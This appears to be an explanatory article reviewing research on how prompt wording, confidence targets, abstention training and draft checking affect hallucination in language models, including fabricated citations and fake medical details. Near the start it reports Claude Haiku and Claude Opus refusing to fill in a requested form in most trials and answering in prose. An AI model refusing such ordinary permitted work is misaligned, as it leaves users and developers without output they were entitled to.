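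Adding an "insufficient evidence" option to every field is easy and worked completely for GPT-5.5, but it did little for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and most of the open models. A developer therefore has to check whether the chosen model uses the option.

Claude Haiku has 0% in the last column because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials. It explained why in prose instead, which a program expecting a completed form would treat as an error. Claude Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. On the support tickets, the Claude models also refused to invent a customer's words, but they filled in every field correctly once they had the transcript.

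Models face the same pressure when they use software tools. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on requests that left out a value a tool needed. The models tended to make up the value instead of holding off on calling the tool.

### Warning that the question may contain errors

A model may explain a user's mistake as though it were real, such as a typing error or a misheard symptom in a doctor's notes. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested this in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. Doctors wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test, and the researchers gave them to six models. In a second round, they added a one-line reminder to the prompt that the information provided might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical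 Misinformation, Study Finds*.

Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) gives the results for the six models. A follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), repeated the experiment with GPT-5. The table shows how often the models accepted or elaborated on the fake detail.

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
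|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

One of the researchers said the errors were cut nearly in half, but the average fell by only a third. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the warning but far better with it, so a model's ordinary behaviour can be a poor guide to how well it responds to an instruction.

This warning probably works better than a bare one because it points the model to something it can examine. The suspicious term is in the prompt, and a model trained on a lot of medical text may have no associations with a newly invented disease. A plausible error, like the slightly altered doses in ClashEval, would be harder to spot.

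The figures still don't show how the warning would perform in a clinic, because every case contained a fake detail and the warning was always justified. Most real notes are largely correct, and a model told to expect errors might question rare but genuine diseases. Omar and colleagues also counted an answer as safe if it simply avoided the fake detail. Such an answer protects the patient from advice based on the error but doesn't tell the doctor that the record needs correcting.

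A related experiment led by Mount Sinai concerned unsafe instructions rather than invented facts. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that brief reminders to verify a request or refer it to someone else reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 open models. The models chose the same category of answer in all ten repeated runs only 80.4% of the time, so one good answer is weak evidence that an instruction works.

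A user's confident tone can have the opposite effect. Le Jeune and colleagues gave models false or controversial claims, worded either tentatively ("Could it be true that...") or with conviction ("I firmly believe that..."). Ten of the 17 models were significantly affected, and were up to 15% worse at rejecting the claims when the wording was confident. A user who is unsure of a detail is better off asking about it than asserting it.

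People also try to make models more factual by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. This had no real effect in Omar's first study. In Roig's document tests, the lowest temperature gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but most models invented fewer answers at higher temperatures. When a wrong answer is the most probable one, a low temperature makes the model give it more consistently.

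### Demanding references from memory

Asking for references can make a model's claims easier to check, but a closed-book model has to write the references from memory too, and it has learned much more about what references look like than about which ones exist. A reference combines a title, authors, a journal, a year and often a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication. These details are arbitrary, like birthdays, and most papers are far more obscure than Marie Curie. The model can produce a correctly formatted reference whether or not it has learned a suitable paper.

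Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, measured how often this happens. They gave four models 144 academic questions and asked for a paragraph with references, without any search tool. They used five versions of the prompt:

1. **Baseline:** exactly five references.
2. **Recent work:** five references from a set range of years, typically about five years ending in 2025.
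3. **Survey:** an overview of several approaches, with eight references.
4. **Non-disclosure:** five references, with an instruction not to claim access to memorised training documents.
5. **Combined:** all three additions together, with eight references.

A program looked up all 17,443 references in two scholarly databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scored the best match for each:

$$s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v .$$

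Here $t$, $a$, $y$ and $v$ measure agreement on the title, authors, year and place of publication. References that scored at least 0.85 counted as existing papers, those below 0.60 as fabrications, and those in between as unresolved. A reference with the right title and year but the wrong authors and journal would score 0.75 and count as unresolved.

These are the shares of references that the program confirmed as existing:

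| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1% | 23.5% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Recent work | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Non-disclosure | 34.9% | 17.5% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Combined | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Many of the remaining references were unresolved. These made up between 36% and 61% of all references, depending on the model and prompt. The researchers checked 35 of them by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, but they couldn't determine whether the other 15 were real. If that sample is typical, about 37% of Claude Sonnet's baseline references were fabricated, compared with the 15.7% that the program labelled as fabricated.

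Asking for recent work did more damage than any other single addition to the prompt. Almost all the references carried a year in the requested range, so at a glance the models seemed to have followed the instruction. But a model that learned about hardly any papers from 2024 can't cite a real one, even though it can easily write "2024" after a title. These older models had seen the least about recent years, so a request for papers from the 1990s might have done much less harm.

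Asking for more references doesn't always lower the share that can be confirmed. With the survey prompt, Claude Sonnet went from about 1.9 confirmed references out of five to 3.8 out of eight, perhaps because an overview lets a model mention well-known papers. That still left about four unconfirmed references for a reader to check. The non-disclosure instruction mostly made errors harder to recognise, because the models left out more DOIs, Llama most of all, and without a DOI a reader has more difficulty establishing whether a paper exists.

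Zhao and colleagues didn't test the instruction most users would try, which is to give only real references and leave out doubtful ones. Every prompt asked for a fixed number of references. The models could have given fewer, but when asked for five they averaged between 4.9 and 5.01. It would be useful to know whether models invent fewer references when a prompt allows them to give two, or none, or whether they just give shorter lists.

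Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with four newer systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, and checked the references against scholarly databases. Stricter citation requirements were associated with higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references. The sample is small, but the result fits what Zhao and colleagues found with older models.

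The documents were still unreliable without the demand, but with these unconstrained prompts Davis and Mahmoud more often found unsupported claims about concepts instead of fabricated references. Such claims may be the worse problem for a careful reader, who can look up a title in a minute but doesn't know where to look to check an unsupported sentence. An invented reference is worse for readers who don't check, because it makes the claim next to it seem verified.

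A model can give references far more easily when it can search, because it can copy the details from a page it has retrieved. Search tools have also produced made-up links, so the references still need checking.

### Short answers and long lists of rules

Many companies tell their assistants to be brief, usually to save money or reading time. Le Jeune and colleagues compared neutral instructions with ones such as "Answer the question briefly", using questions based partly on satirical articles. One question was which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. A good answer has to explain that the story was satire, which takes more words than falsely naming a country. The instruction to be brief significantly affected 11 of the 17 models and lowered their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. The models date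 from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Short answers do less harm when the question contains no mistake. "Warsaw" is a complete answer to where Marie Curie was born, and a longer answer has more room for errors. A longer answer also contains more that an automatic judge could flag. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged 52.9% of 138 answers that two people had found free of hallucinations. When the researchers cut the answers to their core, removing about two thirds of the words, it flagged 23.2%. Comparisons that use such a judge can therefore make short answers look more factual than they are. That bias can't explain the result of Le Jeune and colleagues, because it would have favoured the short answers. A sensible compromise is to ask for short answers but explicitly allow extra space to correct a mistake in the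 question.

A model may also miss an instruction when the prompt contains many others. Eliav asked the five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, such as words to include or avoid. With 10 rules, between 59% and 94% of essays obeyed all of them, depending on the model. With 80 rules, no model obeyed all of them in more than 2% of essays. The models could still have obeyed most of the rules, since a model that obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would satisfy all 80 in only $0.95^{80}$, or about 1.7%, of essays.

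None of Eliav's rules concerned facts, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models would break a rule against inventing them. With 160 rules, moving the rules from the developer's standing instructions to the user's message changed compliance by up to 8.7 percentage points, improving it for some models and reducing it for others. A factuality instruction that works in a short test prompt therefore needs another test inside the full prompt, with the same form and length limit that users will get.

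## Asking a model to abstain when unsure or to check its draft

An instruction to state only facts doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers. A quiz player may accept an answer that is probably right, but a pharmacist looking up a dose needs to be nearly certain. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a *confidence target* in the prompt and having the model abstain when its answer is less likely to be right than the target requires. Another approach is to have the model write a draft and then check the facts in it, either from memory or by searching.

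### The scoring rule

Call the target $t$. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$.

With a target of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The 2025 preprint that proposed these targets gives the penalty as 2. That must be a mistake, because with a penalty of 2, answering would gain points on average at any probability above two thirds.

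A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. Most tests of language models in effect use a target of 0. Conversely, a penalty of $\lambda$ points corresponds to a target of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so with a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

The later version of the proposal, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, in *Nature*), gives $t$ points for abstaining, one for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Answering earns $q$ on average, so it beats abstaining when $q$ is above $t$, the same cut-off as in the earlier version. Both versions recommend adding such rules to the benchmarks developers already compete on, since a separate test for hallucinations is easy to ignore.

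### Penalties that barely change behaviour

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested whether models follow such rules. They gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The prompts allowed the models to abstain, stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and instructed the models to maximize their expected score.

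The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty for wrong answers made almost no difference. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, while declining every question would score zero. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

These scores don't explain why the models kept answering. They may have ignored the penalty, or they may have been so overconfident that answering looked worthwhile. To separate these explanations, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked each model to state its confidence. They then checked whether its decisions matched what that confidence implied under the stated penalty. These are some of their results on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard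 test, averaged over penalties of 10 or more:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched it | Score with the model's own decisions | Score when a program applied the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | 40.3% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.0% | 25.6% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 50.6% | 19.2% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 76.1% | 11.9% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

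Scaling the scores makes them comparable across penalties. GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged about 51%, but it still answered under rules that required at least 91%. Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer had a negligible effect.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. The table gives better support for the claim that models don't act on this information than for the claim that it is useful. Even when a program applied the rule, every score stayed below zero, the score a system would get by declining every question. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average, so overconfidence was a large part of the problem too.

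### Evidence that confidence affects abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, seem to have found the opposite. They turned 1,000 hard factual questions into multiple choice and had GPT-4o pick one of four answers. They measured its confidence by its token probabilities, adjusted using other questions. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and warned the model that some might have no right answer, although all of them had one.

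GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its confidence had been low. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty of the question did.

To test whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They calculated the difference between its average activity on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions. Without this change, the model abstained on 28.2% of the new questions. The largest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the largest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

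This shows that the altered activity drives abstention, but the activity may not represent confidence alone. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstain option, so some of the effect may come from directly making the abstain option more or less likely.

A model can also abstain on the wrong questions even when it uses its confidence to decide. Without the fifth option, GPT-4o got 637 of the 1,000 questions right. With it, the model got 300 right and 134 wrong, and declined 566. Declining 566 questions at random would have left about 276 right and 158 wrong, so the model was only slightly better than chance at choosing which questions to decline.

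In a final experiment, the models had to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it did so far too readily. On questions where its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. With the same prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. They had also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. These choices make sense for studying how abstention works, but the results therefore give little evidence of how often an ordinary prompt will make a model abstain.

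### What the wording does

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve abstention with a longer prompt. In it, they asked the model to state its confidence, listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence, and gave the scores as +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. If $q$ is the probability that an answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when $q - (1-q) > 0.4$, or when $q$ is above 70%.

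Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess anyway. This showed whether the abstention had prevented an error or withheld a right answer. GPT-5 mini gave these results on PopQA, the set of questions about popular and obscure subjects:

| Method | Questions answered | Share of answers that were wrong | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
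| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Program keeps the answers with the highest stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 82.2% |

Simply allowing models to say "I don't know" prevented many errors but lost more than half of the right answers. With a small Llama model from 2024, it left almost no answers (0.2%). The I-CALM prompt lost far fewer right answers. Zong and colleagues report that their prompt targeted errors 28.7% better on average than a program that sorted answers by stated confidence. It did about 8% worse than the program with GPT-5 mini, but 16% better with a Gemini model and 78% better with the small Llama model.

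In a version without the principles, the model abstained on 48.1% of the questions it would have gotten wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 left this almost unchanged, at 47.4%, while raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased it to 77.6%. Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward matters far more than the penalty. But when abstaining earned 40 points and answering earned at most one, the model should have declined every question, and it still answered about two thirds of those it could get right. It seems to have responded to the emphasis on abstaining without working out which choice would score higher.

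*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated these two effects more directly, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a target of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%.

The target itself had almost no effect. With the extra line in place, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher target should have raised the rate. Without the line, the rate fell by 5.5 points. One version made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining a question at one target and answering it at a higher one. The models that already abstained on more than 90% of questions had little room to become more cautious, but four that started much lower increased their abstention rates by at most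 3.4 points.

Moon also tested the models without requiring them to estimate their own confidence. Moon showed each model its own answer and the probability that the answer was right, then asked whether to give it or abstain under the rule. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it perfectly. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this exercise but still hardly adjusted their abstentions on ordinary questions.

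### Why the studies seem to disagree

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Kumaran and colleagues mainly found that models abstain more on questions where their confidence is low. A model can do this and still abstain at nearly the same overall rate whatever the target, as Moon's models did.

The prompts also differed. Kumaran and colleagues listed abstaining as one of the numbered options and told the models to rate their confidence, then compare it with the threshold. Wang and colleagues instead stated a penalty in points, as did Mohamadi and colleagues, so their models had to work out the threshold. Many of the questions in these two studies were also exam problems, which a model may be more inclined to attempt than a question about an obscure person.

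The strongest models may respond better to a target than small ones do. The *Nature* study covered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, according to its published code, *Reproducing the experiments*. Four leading models abstained more as the target rose, but not nearly enough. Moon notes that at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

Users can test whether a model follows a confidence target by asking it the same questions at targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The model should abstain more often as the target rises, and the share of its answers that are correct should be at least as high as each target. It should answer almost none of the questions at 0.9 that it declined at 0.5. A model that abstains on 90% of questions at every setting isn't following the target, though it may look cautious.

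### Letting a program apply the target

A developer can also leave the decision to a program, which collects the model's answer and its confidence and shows the answer only if the confidence exceeds a target. Raising the target then automatically leads to more abstentions. The difficulty is getting a confidence figure that matches how often the model's answers are correct.

Moon's program asked the model whether its answer was correct and read the probability the model gave to "correct". With the raw probabilities from OLMo 3 7B and a target of 0.75, the program averaged −0.887 points per question. It did better after Moon adjusted the probabilities using questions with known answers. The average was −0.042 with 100 such questions, +0.023 with 200 and +0.036 with 2,540, so 200 questions were enough to do slightly better than always abstaining.

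Those questions have to resemble the ones users ask. When Moon adjusted the figures on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and applied them to the more obscure subjects in PopQA, the average score at a target of 0.75 fell below the score for always abstaining. An organisation that has collected 200 of its own questions to compare memory with lookups can also use them for this adjustment, as long as it sets aside other questions for the final test.

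### Training a model to follow a target

If models guess because their training rewarded it, changing the reward should help. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of a model with different penalties, giving one point for a right answer and none for abstaining. They used Qwen3.5-4B and a set of difficult mathematics problems:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% |
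| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% |

The small penalty removed nearly half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. The large one removed more errors but made the model decline about a third of the problems. A training penalty can also be too high. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether.

A developer who needs several levels of caution would have to keep a separate copy of the model for each. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one copy on prompts that stated different penalties. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate copies.

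*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely reason why an earlier attempt to train one model for many confidence targets failed. That attempt used a common training method in which the model writes several responses to a question and the training program scores each one. The program then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

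Suppose four of eight responses are right and four are wrong. With a target of 0.5, the scores are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 and −1. With a target of 0.9, the scores are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the results are again +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation has removed the only difference between the targets. The difference can remain if a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but such groups were rare.

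He and colleagues left out the division. Large penalties at high targets could then dominate training, so they multiplied every score by $(1-t)^b$ and gradually raised $b$ from 0 to 1. By the end, a right answer earned $1-t$ and a wrong one lost $t$. This scaling doesn't change whether answering or abstaining is better, because it multiplies all the scores for a question by the same positive number.

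This method worked, unlike the earlier one. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% that the highest target requires. A larger model with 30 billion weights came much closer to its targets when the researchers pooled the questions from all the tests.

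The method was much less successful with obscure facts. On AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified, two closed-book tests, the larger model's average scores were −0.015 and −0.132. These were better than the −0.198 and −0.309 from ordinary training, but the model would still have done better by declining every question. It had presumably learned to judge its mathematics better than its memory of rare facts.

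Trained abstention can also be sensitive to the wording of a prompt. Moon used a different method to train OLMo 3 7B to abstain below a target. With the target set to 0.75, the model answered only 1% of questions, but adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to at least 93%. A company that asks for short answers therefore needs to test abstention with that instruction included.

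### Checking a draft from memory

Instead of deciding in advance whether to answer, a model can write a draft and look for mistakes in it. In 2023, Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta introduced a method for this called *chain-of-verification*:

1. The model writes a draft, such as a short biography that says Marie Curie was born in Paris.
2. It lists questions that would check the draft's facts, such as "Where was Marie Curie born?"
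3. It answers each question, preferably without the draft in its input, since a model that can see its draft tends to repeat it.
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the answers.

But in the same year, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models asked to review their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Both papers tested models that are now long out of date, and Huang's dealt more with reasoning problems than with facts.

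When a model checks its draft from memory, it uses the same weights that produced the draft. Like repeating the question, this can catch errors that vary between answers, but it is much less likely to catch a popular myth.

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to check their own answers routinely. In their method, VeriFY, a model answers a question, poses and answers a related question, and then answers the original one again. If its two answers to the original question disagree, it abstains. The training examples had to include wrong answers, so the researchers excluded those answers from the training objective to avoid teaching the errors.

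The reported reduction in hallucinations was 9.7% to 53.3% across models, with a 0.4% to 5.7% loss in recall because the models withheld some right answers. Some effects were larger than these ranges. The table compares VeriFY with two other methods on TriviaQA. Its last two columns show the score for each set of results under the scoring rule, in points per 100 questions.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Score at $t=0.5$ | Score at $t=0.75$ |
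|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 67.1% | 32.2% | 34.9 | −29.5 |
| Trained to decline questions it had got wrong | 52.9% | 7.9% | 45.0 | 29.2 |
| Abstains when repeated answers disagree | 54.9% | 6.9% | 48.0 | 34.2 |
| VeriFY | 60.9% | 9.8% | 51.1 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 79.9% | 14.8% | 65.1 | 35.5 |
| Trained to decline questions it had got wrong | 70.2% | 9.5% | 60.7 | 41.7 |
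| Abstains when repeated answers disagree | 58.4% | 2.1% | 56.3 | 52.1 |
| VeriFY | 75.0% | 10.1% | 64.9 | 44.7 |

Altinisik and colleagues prefer VeriFY because it keeps more right answers, and it scores best for Qwen at a target of 0.5. At 0.75, though, comparing repeated answers works better for both models. For Llama at 0.5, the original model scores slightly higher than all three methods. There may be no best method for every use, so a buyer should choose a target before comparing methods like these.

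### Checking a draft by searching

A search can catch errors that a model repeats consistently, because the evidence comes from outside the model's weights. In the earlier comparison of ways to spot false claims, web search results improved a model's ratings only modestly, though that test mostly used small models.

For a narrow task, an automatic filter may be enough. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes MedROAD V3, which estimates the risk that a hospital patient's condition will worsen. When the risk is high enough for an alert, a language model writes a short explanation, and a filter checks its factual grounding. If the text fails the system's checks, the system replaces it with a fixed template.

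This suits a short summary of a patient's risk score, where the facts are already in the system and a plain template is an acceptable substitute. It would be less useful for an open question about a rare disease. Boulanger has not yet evaluated the quality of the texts in clinical use.

When a system does search, the wording of the search matters. Searching for "Marie Curie born in Paris" is more likely to find pages that repeat the mistake than searching for "Where was Marie Curie born?" This is also why the draft is kept out of view in chain-of-verification. The checking model should also see any pages that disagree with the draft, instead of stopping at the first one that supports it.

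A system doesn't have to search for every answer. If searching makes an answer take four times as long, searching for a quarter of answers raises the average time by 75%, instead of 300% for searching every time. The system could search whenever the model abstains or gives different answers to the same question. That would miss errors the model repeats, so the system should always search when a question is about medicine doses or another high-risk subject.
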